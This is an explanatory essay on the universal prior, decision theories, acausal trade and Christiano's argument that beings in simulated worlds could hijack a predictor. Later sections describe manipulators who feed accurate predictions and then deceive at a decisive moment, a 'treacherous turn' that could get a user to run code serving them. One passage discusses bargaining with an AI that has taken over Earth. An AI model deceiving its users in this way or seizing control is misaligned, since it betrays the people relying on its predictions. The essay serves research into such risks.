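# Acausal trade across the multiverse and the malign universal prior

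## What is the universal prior, and what do decision theories disagree about?

The universal prior is an idealised rule for prediction that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data seen so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs simulate whole worlds. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings in those worlds could shape what the programs output and so mislead whoever relies on the rule. The essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* later gave the argument in more detail. People still question whether worlds that never come into contact can influence each other this way, and whether a sensible reasoner would leave itself open to such influence.

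Acausal trade raises the same question of influence without contact. In such a trade, parties who cannot affect or signal each other still act for mutual benefit, each by reasoning about the other. Understanding both ideas requires knowing how the universal prior turns programs into predictions and how decision theories disagree about dealing with people one cannot affect.

### Programs as hypotheses

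The usual Bayesian method of prediction starts with a list of hypotheses and a set of starting weights for them, called the prior. When new data arrive, the predictor multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to those data, then rescales the weights so they sum to one. The forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. The method doesn't specify which hypotheses to list or what weights to start with.

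In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical study of induction by computer programs, proposed listing every program and halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) describes this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data with Occam's advice to prefer the simplest.

The halving comes from coin flips. Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program given to it in the right code, and write its program at random, one fair flip per bit. The chance of writing one particular program of n bits is 2^−n. The universal prior probability of a string x is then the chance that the machine prints something beginning with x:

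M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum leaves out any program that is just a shorter one with unused bits added to the end, since including it would count the same program twice. Those unused bits also explain why short programs get more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, start by treating all programs of some large length L as equally likely. A program that uses only its first 10 bits has 2^(L−10) versions among the 2^L programs of that length, so together these versions have a probability of 2^−10. A program that uses fewer bits has more versions and therefore a higher total probability.

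Hutter and colleagues give the example of a string of a hundred 1s. Fair coin flips would produce it with probability 2^−100, about one in 10^30. M gives it a far higher probability because a program that prints 1s forever is very short. Nearly all of that probability comes from programs that will go on printing 1s.

To predict the next bit, compare the weight of the programs that continue with a 1 to the weight of all the programs that have matched the data:

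M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. Solomonoff induction is the name for prediction by this rule. (The probabilities for 0 and 1 can sum to slightly less than one, because some programs print x and then compute forever without printing anything more. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, rescales them to remove the gap.)

Each program prints one definite string, so a program that contradicts the data drops out, and one that matches keeps its full weight. The odds between two matching programs therefore stay the same, however much data comes in, until their outputs differ.

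Suppose exactly two programs fit everything seen so far, one of 490 bits and one of 500. Their weights are 2^−490 and 2^−500. Both are tiny, but only their ratio matters, and it is 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. The shorter program therefore has about 99.9% of the total weight and the longer one about 0.1%. If the shorter program outputs a 1 next and the longer one a 0, the forecast is a 1 with about 99.9% probability. If a 0 then appears, the 490-bit program is ruled out and the 500-bit program has all the weight.

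A program ten bits shorter than another therefore gets about a thousand times as much weight, and one twenty bits shorter gets about a million times as much. But many longer programs can together match the weight of a shorter one. For example, 1,024 different 500-bit programs that all make the same forecast would together have as much weight as the single 490-bit program.

### How well the prior predicts

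The main argument for the universal prior is a theorem that Solomonoff proved in 1978. Suppose some process μ generates the data, possibly with an element of chance, and suppose a computer could calculate its probabilities. Write K(μ) for the description length of the process, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it on the chosen machine. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to the next bit and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squared errors, over an infinite future, is at most (ln 2 / 2) times the description length:

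Σₙ E[ (M(1 | x₁…xₙ) − μ(1 | x₁…xₙ))² ] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

For a process of 500 bits, the right-hand side is about 173. Because the infinite sum is finite, its terms must shrink towards zero, so the forecasts converge on the true probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter state the bound without the factor of one half, since they sum the errors on both possible next bits, and they allow for a small additive constant.

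A simpler case shows why such a bound holds. Let the data be a fixed sequence that some 500-bit program prints. That program always matches the data, so M of the data so far never falls below 2^−500. M of the data so far is also the product of the probabilities that the rule gave to the bits that occurred. A bit's surprise is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach its forecast probability, so a bit forecast at one half has one bit of surprise, and a bit forecast at one in a thousand has about ten. The total surprise therefore never exceeds 500 bits, which allows the rule at most 500 coin-toss guesses, or about 50 mistakes made with 99.9% confidence.

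The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) notes that total bounds guarantee nothing about the next forecast. One mistake on the bit that decides a large investment might do far more harm than fifty confident mistakes scattered over a trillion unimportant bits.

A tighter bound applies to errors still to come. After n bits of data, it is roughly ln 2 times the sum of the description lengths of the process, given the data so far, and of the number n. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of an endlessly repeating image with a description length of a million bits. At the outset the bound allows something like a million errors, but once the image has appeared in full, an instruction to repeat it describes the rest of the process in a few bits. The bound is therefore much more useful when the future resembles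 the past. But for a typical n near a trillion, the description length of n alone is about forty bits, so the bound still allows a few bad errors at a moment that matters.

### What the prior cannot do, and what it leaves out

No computer can calculate M exactly. It would need to know whether each program that has not yet printed x will eventually do so, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out a general method for determining this. A computer can estimate M(x) by running more and more programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The estimate only rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how far below it the estimate still is. Forecasts are harder to approximate, because a forecast is a ratio of two such estimates and can move away from the right answer before it comes back.

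Any rule that learns every computable pattern must itself be uncomputable, as an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a short version. Given any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor never learns this sequence, because its probability for the correct next bit never rises above one half.

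The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. If a c-bit translation program lets one machine imitate another, then nothing takes more than c extra bits to describe on the first machine than on the second. Hutter argues that c is reasonable for natural machines, and he counts 100 bits as reasonable. That is small next to a data set of billions of bits, but large next to the ten-bit gap in the example above. A shift of 100 bits changes odds by a factor of about 10^30, so a different machine that isn't obviously contrived could give the 500-bit program much more weight than the 490-bit one. Solomonoff regards this freedom as useful because researchers can build what they already know about a subject into the machine, by giving short codes to concepts that seem likely to help.

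Finally, the formula counts bits of program and nothing else. A program that needs 10^100 steps for each bit of output has exactly the same weight as an equally long program that answers at once. Simulating a universe in full detail therefore costs nothing beyond the bits that specify it. (Some other priors charge for running time as well, which matters for any predictor that people could build.)

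Philosophers have used these facts to question whether the prior should be called "universal". Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff's approach seeks a predictor that learns every computable pattern and that someone could actually run. The approach relaxes the second demand by requiring only that the predictor can be approximated, but anyone using an approximation has to stop at some point and issue a forecast. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument shows that it can't learn every computable pattern.

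Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders of the prior answer the worry about the choice of machine by saying that different universal priors come to agree in the long run, and the worry about computability by pointing to approximations. They can't give both answers, because two computable approximations may not agree even in the long run.

Sterkenburg is also sceptical about Occam's razor. The predictor is reliable because it gives every computable process some positive weight, and many ways of assigning weights would do that. The theorem therefore does not justify giving short programs extra weight.

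It seems hard to call the universal prior "completely objective", as Rathmanner and Hutter do, when the choice of machine can change the odds by a factor of 10^30. Sterkenburg also seems right that the theorem doesn't single out a particular prior. But these are doubts about whether anyone should adopt the universal prior, while Christiano's argument is about what would happen to someone who adopted it or something close to it. For his argument, the dependence on the machine mainly makes the numbers uncertain.

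### Reading bits out of a simulated world

So far the programs could be anything that prints bits. The ones that matter most here simulate a world. Suppose a user (a person, machine or civilisation that bases a decision on the universal prior) has a camera pointed at the street and wants to predict its next frame. The data are the camera's past readings, written out as one long string. Somewhere on the list is a program that does the following:

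1. It sets up the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe.
2. It runs the simulation forward.
3. It finds the camera within the simulated universe and prints the brightness values on the sensor, in order, in the format that the user's string has.

The user hopes that the intended model, meaning this program or one very like it, will have most of the weight. Its third step is its output channel, the rule that turns some part of a simulated world into a string of bits.

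Specifying the output channel also takes bits. Leon Lang points out in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* that nobody observes the whole history of the universe, so a hypothesis has to describe both the universe and the observer's place in it, in space and time. With invented numbers, physics and the starting state might take 300 bits, and finding the camera and decoding its readings another 190, for a total of 490. If physics involves real chance, either the program also has to include a record of how the chance events turned out, or the hypothesis has to give probabilities instead of definite bits. Hutter shows that the two treatments give the same overall prior, up to a constant factor.

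The same simulated universe supports a vast number of output channels. One might read a different camera and another the temperature of a particular rock. Nearly all of them disagree with the user's data within a few bits and are ruled out. But a program's weight doesn't depend on whether it reads from the right place, or even from the right universe. A program might simulate a world with quite different physics, read bits from some spot in it, and print exactly what the user's camera has recorded. As long as its output keeps matching, it keeps its weight of 2^−length. In most worlds such a match would be very unlikely. It would be more likely if the simulated world contained beings who had worked out what the user's camera sees and were deliberately writing it where the output channel reads.

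### Three decision theories and one copy

Such beings and the user have no ordinary way to reach each other. Whether either side has a reason to act with the other in mind depends on what makes a choice rational, and the main theories of rational choice disagree about that. A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself is enough to show the disagreement.

A player sits in a closed room, and a perfect copy of her sits in another with the same instructions. Each can either keep $1 or send $3 to the other, and neither learns what the other did until the game is over. If both send, each leaves with $3. If both keep, each leaves with $1. If only one sends, the sender gets nothing and the keeper gets $4.

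Under causal decision theory, she chooses the act with the best effects. Her choice doesn't affect the copy's. Whatever the copy does, keeping the dollar leaves her $1 better off than sending it, so she keeps it. The copy reasons the same way, and each of them leaves with $1.

Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. She and her copy think alike, so if she sends, the copy is almost certainly sending too, and she can expect about $3. If she keeps, the copy is almost certainly keeping too, and she can expect about $1. So she sends. The copy does not have to be perfect. If the other player makes the same choice as her with probability q, she can expect 3q dollars on average from sending and 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars from keeping, so sending is better news whenever q is above two thirds.

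Causal theorists object that this confuses causing a good result with getting evidence of one. They say the player's choice doesn't affect the copy's, so a player who sends has wasted a dollar. Evidential theorists tend to answer that pairs who reason their way end up with three times as much money as pairs who reason causally.

Under updateless decision theory, she follows the policy that looked best before she had observed anything, taking into account everything that depends on that policy. Both players are running the same policy, so it determines what happens in both rooms. "Send" gives each player $3 and "keep" gives each $1, so she sends, as she would under evidential decision theory.

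The two theories disagree once one player can see the other's move. Suppose a coin toss decides who goes first, and the second player sees the first player's move before she chooses. If $3 has arrived, an evidential reasoner keeps her dollar, because she has already seen her copy's move and her own choice can no longer give her evidence about it. Keeping leaves her with $4, and sending would leave her with $3. A first player who can work this out expects nothing back, so she keeps her dollar too. They end up with $1 each, as two causal reasoners would.

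The updateless player compares policies from the standpoint of before the coin toss. "Send if first, and if second, send whenever the other has sent" gives each player $3. "Send if first, but always keep if second" gives $0 in the first role and $4 in the second, an average of $2. Always keeping gives $1. She therefore follows the first policy, and if she turns out to be second, she sends the $3 even though she already has the copy's money and nothing she does now can take it away.

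Many people find that last step hard to accept, since at that moment she gives up a dollar and gets nothing in return. The argument for taking it is that only players who would do so ever receive the $3.

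## What is acausal trade, and when could it work?

Each player in the copy game knows that the other exists, what she wants and how she thinks. In acausal trade, the two parties have to work this out for themselves. According to *Acausal trade*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, they may not even have direct evidence that the other exists.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives an example of such a trade. One civilisation cares only about reducing suffering and has already removed most of it from its own world. Another, in a world the first can never reach, cares about art and interesting lives. It is running out of ways to get more of either, but its world still contains many suffering beings it could help with little effort. If each civilisation spends some effort on what the other values, both get more of what they value than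 if each pursues only its own values.

To make this trade, the first civilisation has to infer that the second one exists. It can't observe the second civilisation, so the evidence has to come from physics (on a popular cosmological model, space is infinite) and from what it knows about how intelligence evolves. Then it has to infer what the other civilisation values, perhaps by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values in general.

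Each civilisation also has to infer how the other decides. The trade needs a partner whose decision depends in some way on one's own, because a civilisation that would always help, or never help, gives others no reason to help it. The two sides must then arrive at the same terms without negotiating. After that, each acts in its own world and never finds out whether the other did its part.

For an evidential reasoner, never finding out what the other side did is an advantage. In the copy game, she stopped cooperating once she had seen the other player's move. But the trade also requires both sides to care about places they will never see. LessWrong argues that people already do this when they grieve over suffering in distant countries or past centuries.

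### A deal in numbers

Suppose two civilisations each have 100 units of resources, and each can use 50 of them to produce 150 units of what the other values. If neither does this, each has 100. If both do, each keeps 50 and receives 150, for a total of 200.

Whether giving is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the probability that the other side gives. Call that increase d. The expected gain from giving is then

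150d − 50,

which is positive only if d is more than one third. A causal decision theorist takes d to be zero and expects to lose 50. For an evidential reasoner, d is also zero if the partner is 90% likely to give whatever happens. A generous partner is not enough.

Now suppose the first civilisation thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the partner exists. If the partner does exist, there is a 0.5 probability that it will reciprocate because of the first civilisation's choice. Then d is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the expected gain is 45 − 50 = −5. The deal fails, even though both sides would double their holdings if both gave.

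If the partner's existence were 70% likely, d would be 0.35 and the deal would barely be worth making, with an expected gain of 2.5 units. But the partner also has to guess correctly what the first civilisation values. If the chance of that is 80%, the effective d drops to 0.28 and the deal is again not worth making. Each further thing to infer multiplies d by another number below one, so a trade between strangers needs either a very large surplus or a strong link between the two decisions.

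### Correlated decisions

One possible link is that the two sides reason alike. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested this on 20 friends and colleagues, who each had to choose between C and D without talking to the others. In Oesterheld's simplified version of the game, choosing C gives every other player $2, and choosing D gives $5 to the player who chooses it. Each player gets $38 if all 20 choose C, but only $5 if all choose D. Yet a player always gets $5 more by choosing D than by choosing C, whatever the others do.

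Hofstadter argued that equally rational people facing the same problem will reach the same answer, so each should choose C (cooperate). He called this superrationality. Fourteen of his friends chose D (defect) and six chose C, though some of the six did so for other reasons. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector. Scott Buresh came close to Hofstadter's argument. He assumed that everyone thought as he did, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and estimated that about a third of the group would cooperate. He then defected because he calculated that it would earn him about three times as much. He had used his similarity to the others to predict their choices, but he treated those choices as fixed when he made his own.

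Some evidence suggests that people reason this way without noticing. In prisoner's dilemma experiments that Oesterheld cites, 97% of participants defected when they learned that the other player had defected, 84% when they learned that the other had cooperated, and only 63% without knowing the other's choice. An evidential reasoner would show that pattern, as in the copy game, but the standard explanation is that people are being irrational. Oesterheld doubts that people have strong intuitions of this kind, so he thinks superrational reasoners correlate only weakly with the average person.

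Gary Drescher developed the idea in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. He argued that the person one helps need not be able to return the favour. Suppose Ann can help only Bob, Bob can help only Carol, and Carol can help only Ann. If all three think alike, Ann's decision to help Bob is evidence that Carol will help Ann.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, extends this to parties who are not alike. LessWrong's page gives a toy case with two goals, one that needs a lot of time and one that needs a lot of space. A program written to serve the first goal may run in a world with plenty of space but little time, where it can do little for its own goal but a great deal for the other. So the best program for the first goal may be one that serves the second goal in such worlds, provided that the best program for the second goal serves the first in worlds with plenty of time but little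 space.

That proviso matters a lot. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Who's afraid of acausal trades* pointed out that choosing a shared policy works well for parties who are already coordinated, such as one person at different times, but doesn't create coordination between strangers who had never thought about each other. That seems right, so updateless reasoning doesn't remove the need to estimate how the partner decides.

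Oesterheld proposes applying superrationality across a multiverse, which for him can also be a single universe that is large enough. He reserves "acausal trade" for parties who model each other in detail, and treats superrationality as the easy special case in which similarity replaces that modeling. He argues that the correlation with any one distant agent can be tiny and still matter because there are so many of them. If an agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, then 10 million more of them will cooperate on average.

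An increase of 1% is far below the one third that the deal above required, but large numbers help because they change the losses as well as the gains. Suppose a billion civilisations share one's values, a billion hold the other side's values, and one's own choice to give makes each of them 1% more likely to give. Then 10 million more like-minded civilisations give up 50 units each, so one's values lose 500 million units across the multiverse. But 10 million more civilisations on the other side produce 150 units each, so one's values gain 1.5 billion. The 50 units given up at home hardly matter. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, derives a general version in which the home term drops out when there are many players.

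The 1% figure appears on both sides of that comparison, so a much smaller figure would give the same result, as long as the numbers are large enough. The result depends on the ratio between the two percentages. If one's choice makes like-minded civilisations 1% more likely to give and the others only 0.25% more likely, the loss is still 500 million but the gain is only 375 million, so the trade is not worth making.

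So it matters whether people correlate only with near-copies of themselves, who mostly share their values. Oesterheld doubts this, since an agent can combine the same decision theory with almost any values, but he grants that firm conclusions are hard to draw without an agreed theory. The ratio could therefore be close to one or well below a third, and the case for cooperating depends on which.

Oesterheld has a better answer to the worry that some agents might do the opposite of whatever one does. In a large group, agents' choices can all be strongly positively correlated with each other, but they can't all be strongly negatively correlated. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs among n agents can be as high as 1/4 but never lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is practically zero for a billion agents.

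The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), whose predecessor used the idea in some of its research, now calls it evidential cooperation in large worlds. CLR's *Overview* lists work up to 2025 but says the topic is not currently one of the center's research priorities.

### Paying a simulated partner

The other way to create a link is for one party to simulate the other and reward it. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, applies this to an AI that has taken over the Earth and is deciding whether to leave humanity alive. Elsewhere in the multiverse, civilisations that kept control of their AIs could simulate such takeovers and give a simulated AI resources in the real world if it spares its simulated humans. An AI that can't tell whether it is in a simulation then has a selfish reason to spare the people around it. Matolcsi traces the idea to a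 message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007.

In defending the proposal, Matolcsi gave a simple case. Suppose half of all civilisations keep control of their AI, and each of those runs two simulations of a takeover. For every AI that really took over there are then two simulated ones, so an AI that knows only this should think it has a 2/3 chance of being simulated. Suppose also that a simulated AI gets ten real planets for giving up one simulated planet, while a real AI that gives up a planet simply loses it. Sparing the planet then brings an average of

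(2/3 × 10) − (1/3 × 1) ≈ 6.3 planets.

With these payments, it is worth sparing the planet whenever the chance of being in a simulation is above 1/11.

Even an AI that follows causal decision theory would accept this offer, because if it is in a simulation, its act causes the simulators to deliver what they offered. It doesn't need to resemble the simulators or reason about their policy in any unusual way. But the simulators' side is acausal, because delivering gains them nothing in their own world and doesn't cause any AI elsewhere to spare anyone. To follow through, they need to have bound themselves before they knew whether they would keep control, or to follow something like updateless decision theory.

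Nate Soares, who had argued that decision theory won't save humanity from such an AI, objected that the simulators don't know which AIs to simulate. Suppose there are 2^N equally plausible AIs and the simulators can run only a few. Then the chance that they run any particular one is lower by a factor of about 2^N, and an AI that considers its own details should conclude that it is almost certainly real. Matolcsi replied that the AI doesn't know which AIs really arise either, so its details are equally surprising whether it is real or simulated, and the factor cancels. Soares answered that the laws of physics and a simple early universe narrow down which AIs are real far more than any simulator's guesses could.

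Whether the factor cancels seems to depend on how much the AI knows about the real distribution of AIs compared with what the simulators know. A newly built AI probably knows less than a civilisation that has had a very long time to study the question, which favours Matolcsi. But if, as Soares thinks, an AI should give a short physical explanation for its own existence even though it can't check it, the simulators would need to run an enormous number of simulations.

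### Programs that read each other's code

There are proofs about cooperation without communication, but they cover a much easier case. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

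When players submit programs to play the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that this cooperation is fragile. Adding a comment to one copy, or rewriting it in another programming language, makes both programs defect.

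Critch studied a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit FairBot, because in a sound proof system there is no proof that a defector will cooperate. When FairBot plays itself, both copies cooperate if the limit is large enough. This is surprising because each copy seems to need proof that the other will go first, which suggests that both will search until they reach the limit and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

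The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L has a short proof, then both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose that L has a short proof. The proof system can then verify that proof, and combining L with the fact that L has a proof gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, because that is how the code works.
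3. So if L has a short proof, both FairBots cooperate. But that is exactly what L states, so steps 1 and 2 have proved L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and by step 3 both FairBots cooperate.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch showed that, for a large enough search limit, the proofs are short enough for real programs to find. Any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the other will cooperate will cooperate with each other, even if they aren't identical, as long as their search limits are large enough and grow suitably with the length of the opponent's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since proved, in a form that a computer can check, that FairBot cooperates with itself (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

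This also answers the common objection that acausal trade requires A to simulate B, who is simulating A, and so on forever. FairBot doesn't simulate anything, but simulation can also work if the programs sometimes stop at random. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations has an average length of about 1/ε, or about a hundred steps if ε is 1%. The last program cooperates, so every program before it does too.

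The simple version fails with three players because each program has to simulate two others, so new simulations start faster than the random stops can end them. Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program draw its depth first, then give smaller depths to the programs it simulates. Simulation also has a practical advantage over proof, since it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

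So the regress isn't fatal. The larger gap between these results and acausal trade is that the programs read each other's code, whereas distant civilisations have to guess. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the pure equilibria of the program game then produce exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game. This condition always holds if the programs learn nothing about each other, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

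A civilisation that has only imagined its partner seems to be in that position, because if the partner changed its mind, the imagined version would stay the same. In response to worries about cheating, LessWrong's page says that a sufficiently intelligent partner would predict the change of mind too. But that assumes the prediction depends on what the other side actually does, which guessing, unlike reading the other side's code, doesn't guarantee.

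The theorem doesn't rule out superrationality, because it assumes the other player's program stays fixed when comparing each player's options, and a superrational player denies that the other's choice is independent of her own. It does mean that strangers can't rely on Löb's theorem to cooperate. They need either correlated decisions or very accurate predictions made from a distance.

### Choosing among bargains

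Even partners who are sure of each other may not settle on the same deal. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who can send each other cake but can't talk. Player 1 has one strawberry cake and one vanilla, and likes vanilla twice as much. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. In the first division below, which is Oesterheld's, player 1 gets one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 gets one strawberry and player 3 gets two vanilla. An alternative is to give both strawberry cakes to player 2 and two vanilla cakes to each of the others. Counting a cake of a player's less-preferred flavour as 1, the players get:

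| | No trade | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Player 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Everyone prefers either division to no trade, but player 1 prefers the first and player 2 the second. Infinitely many other divisions also leave everyone better off. If each player sends cake according to a different division, some may end up worse off than with no trade.

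Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the players' utilities. Treutlein agrees that they must do this to avoid wasting possible gains, but argues against setting the weights by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, because that can leave some players worse off than with no deal. Treutlein suggests that players might instead converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over the no-trade outcome. In the cake example, those products are 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 for the first division and 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 for the second, so the second is better by this measure.

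Strangers could reasonably converge on a rule with good mathematical properties, but there are alternatives to the Nash solution, and its result depends on what counts as the no-trade outcome. If players could make threats, that outcome might be worse than if everyone pursued their own goals independently. Treutlein also shows that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the Nash bargain and trading among themselves. Correlated reasoning alone does little to narrow the options. Treutlein proves that for any outcome that is better for everyone than the ordinary equilibrium, there are beliefs about how the players' choices are correlated under which each player does best by playing her part in that outcome.

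Uncertainty also makes the bargains smaller. The researcher Stuart Armstrong calls one such effect the "double decrease". Suppose that raising a partner's utility by x costs x²/2 of one's own, so that the first bit of help is almost free and each further bit costs more. If both partners certainly exist, each should help until the next bit costs as much as it brings back, at x = 1. Each then pays 1/2 and receives 1, for a gain of 1/2. Now suppose each thinks the other exists with probability q. Help is then worth giving only up to x = q. Each pays q²/2 and receives q with probability q, so the expected gain is

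q² − q²/2 = q²/2.

At q = 0.6 the gain is 0.18, which is 36% of the gain under certainty. It falls both because the partner may not be there and because a partner who is there gives less. Some trade still happens at any positive q, unlike in the all-or-nothing deal of 50 units for 150. In Treutlein's models, the gains also fall roughly with the square of the probability when the returns to resources follow a square root, but more slowly when they follow a logarithm. The square relationship therefore isn't a general law, but it is a reason to expect little from trades with unlikely partners.

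### Unknown partners

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows who the partners are. LessWrong's page suggests that an agent could spread its favours over many possible partners, in proportion to how likely each one is to exist. Oesterheld considers the objection that people will never know enough about distant values to act on them, and replies that people don't know how common their own values are either. People on Earth hold a wide variety of values, so nobody should assume that their own are typical. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to give their own values all the weight, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether a particular favour is worth doing.

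In a discussion of Christiano's argument, a sceptic asked whether anyone had described even a toy collection of possible worlds in which attempting acausal trade would be rational. The sceptic wanted a collection that nobody had picked for the purpose, such as all the well-formed programs in some very simple programming language. Traders might be extremely rare in that collection, and they might be far outnumbered by programs that get the multiverse wrong and do favours for partners who don't exist.

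Treutlein's model has many players in separate universes, each with its own values and its own beliefs about the others, and calculates the gains from trade for any set of beliefs. But it takes those beliefs as inputs, including any doubts about whether the others are superrational, and it assumes that all players start from the same prior. In the deal of 50 units for 150, the model would take the 0.6 and the 0.5 as given. Calculating them would require working out how often worlds produce agents who reason in the required way, and how strongly the decisions of agents with different values are correlated.

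## How could beings inside a short program gain control of predictions?

Acausal trade requires each side to guess what the other will do in return, whereas Christiano's argument about the universal prior requires only one side to guess. Someone who uses the prior to make predictions doesn't have to think about other worlds, because the prior already gives weight to every program that has matched the data so far, including programs that simulate worlds with people in them. If those people can work out what the user will observe next, they can influence the prediction.

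### The argument step by step

Christiano set this out in a 2016 post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* About five years later he retold it as a story about humanity's distant future, because he thought most readers had given up on the original. Put together, the two versions go like this:

1. Some very short programs simulate large worlds with regular laws. Christiano expects that Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with only two to four internal states can probably do it. Such a program contains only the laws and a starting state, and everything else in the world follows from running it.
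2. Life appears somewhere in some of these worlds and spreads. After a long enough time, its descendants control most of what happens there.
3. Their scientists discover the complete laws and the starting state. They find that in some programming languages their whole world has a very short description. What happens in their world therefore affects the universal prior of anyone who measures length in one of those languages.
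4. They work out how a program that simulates their world might turn part of it into a string of bits. If the world began with a single live cell, for example, one of the simplest output channels would read that cell at regular intervals. They look for simple channels that they can control.
5. They search other worlds for users who rely on such a prior to make important decisions, and estimate what data those users will see. They favour users whose version of the prior gives their own world a lot of weight.
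6. They pick one of these users at random, with the most important ones the most likely, and write that user's data into the channels.
7. When the user reaches a decision that the manipulators care about, they write something false. This is the treacherous turn.

Only a few civilisations need to attempt this. If one in a thousand does, their combined weight falls to a thousandth of what it would otherwise be, about the same as if the program were ten bits longer. The attempt may also take few resources, since they only have to control the few places that are easiest to read. In the retelling, they run extreme high-energy experiments, build a gigantic structure and set up huge numbers of cameras, because different programs might read any of these, but they never find out whether any of it worked.

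Beings who target one particular user's data face a penalty similar to the one the intended model faces for picking out one camera from everything else in its world. Suppose there are a million users worth misleading. If a civilisation writes data for one of them at random, it has a one in a million chance of choosing any given user, which is a penalty of about twenty bits. If it instead writes each user's data in a different place, a program needs about twenty extra bits to specify which place to read.

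The manipulators also can't see what the user's camera records, so they have to calculate it or guess. If the data depend on real chance events, such as fair coin flips, they need one bit for each flip they guess, but the intended model also needs a bit to record how it came out. Detailed history is a bigger problem. Christiano conceded that an exact simulation of the user's past might give much better predictions but take a great deal of computation, and that this could make the prior harmless once a user has conditioned it on real data. But he thought the largest worlds might have enough computing power to run such simulations.

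Suppose that, in the earlier example, the 490-bit program simulates a civilisation of manipulators and the 500-bit program is the intended model. Both have matched a trillion bits of camera data, so the user's next forecast still gives 99.9% probability to whatever the manipulators write. If the manipulators lie and the user then sees the truth, their program contradicts the data and loses all its weight. They can lie to this user only once, so they have a reason to wait for a decision that matters enough to them. Christiano suspects that some civilisations would never lie and would keep predicting accurately.

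A single false prediction could be enough for manipulators to influence the user's world. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives a deliberately contrived example in which the user uses the prior to decide what program to write and run next. Manipulators who control the answer could have the user run a program that serves their values, or even one that contains the manipulators themselves, which would bring them into the user's world.

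### When a detour is shorter

The shortest program that predicts a camera's output could work by simulating somebody else's world. Xu explains how such a detour can save space with an invented programming language called python^10. It works like ordinary Python, except that it deletes every letter or digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer has typed it ten times in a row. The command "print" takes 50 characters. But Python also has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program. Letters inside quotation marks don't need repeating, so a programmer can use 40 characters to type "exec" and write everything else in ordinary Python.

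For a program that prints "Hello, world!", the direct version takes 67 characters and the detour takes 66. For a program with a thousand letters, the direct version takes about 10,000 and the detour little more than 1,000. So for nearly every task, the shortest python^10 program is really a Python program. If python^10 had some security feature that Python lacks, those programs would all bypass it.

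Xu then considers four ways to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate this one, then print what the person types in their simulation. The first two programs need a complicated starting state, since rooms and planets are full of detail. The third may have a much simpler starting state, but it has to find one person in an entire universe. If the other universe is simpler than this one, the fourth program might be the shortest.

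In python^10, counting the characters shows that the indirect program is shorter. Nobody can do that count for programs that model a real person or camera, so the example shows only that the shortest program may work in a way its user didn't expect.

### How short could the program be?
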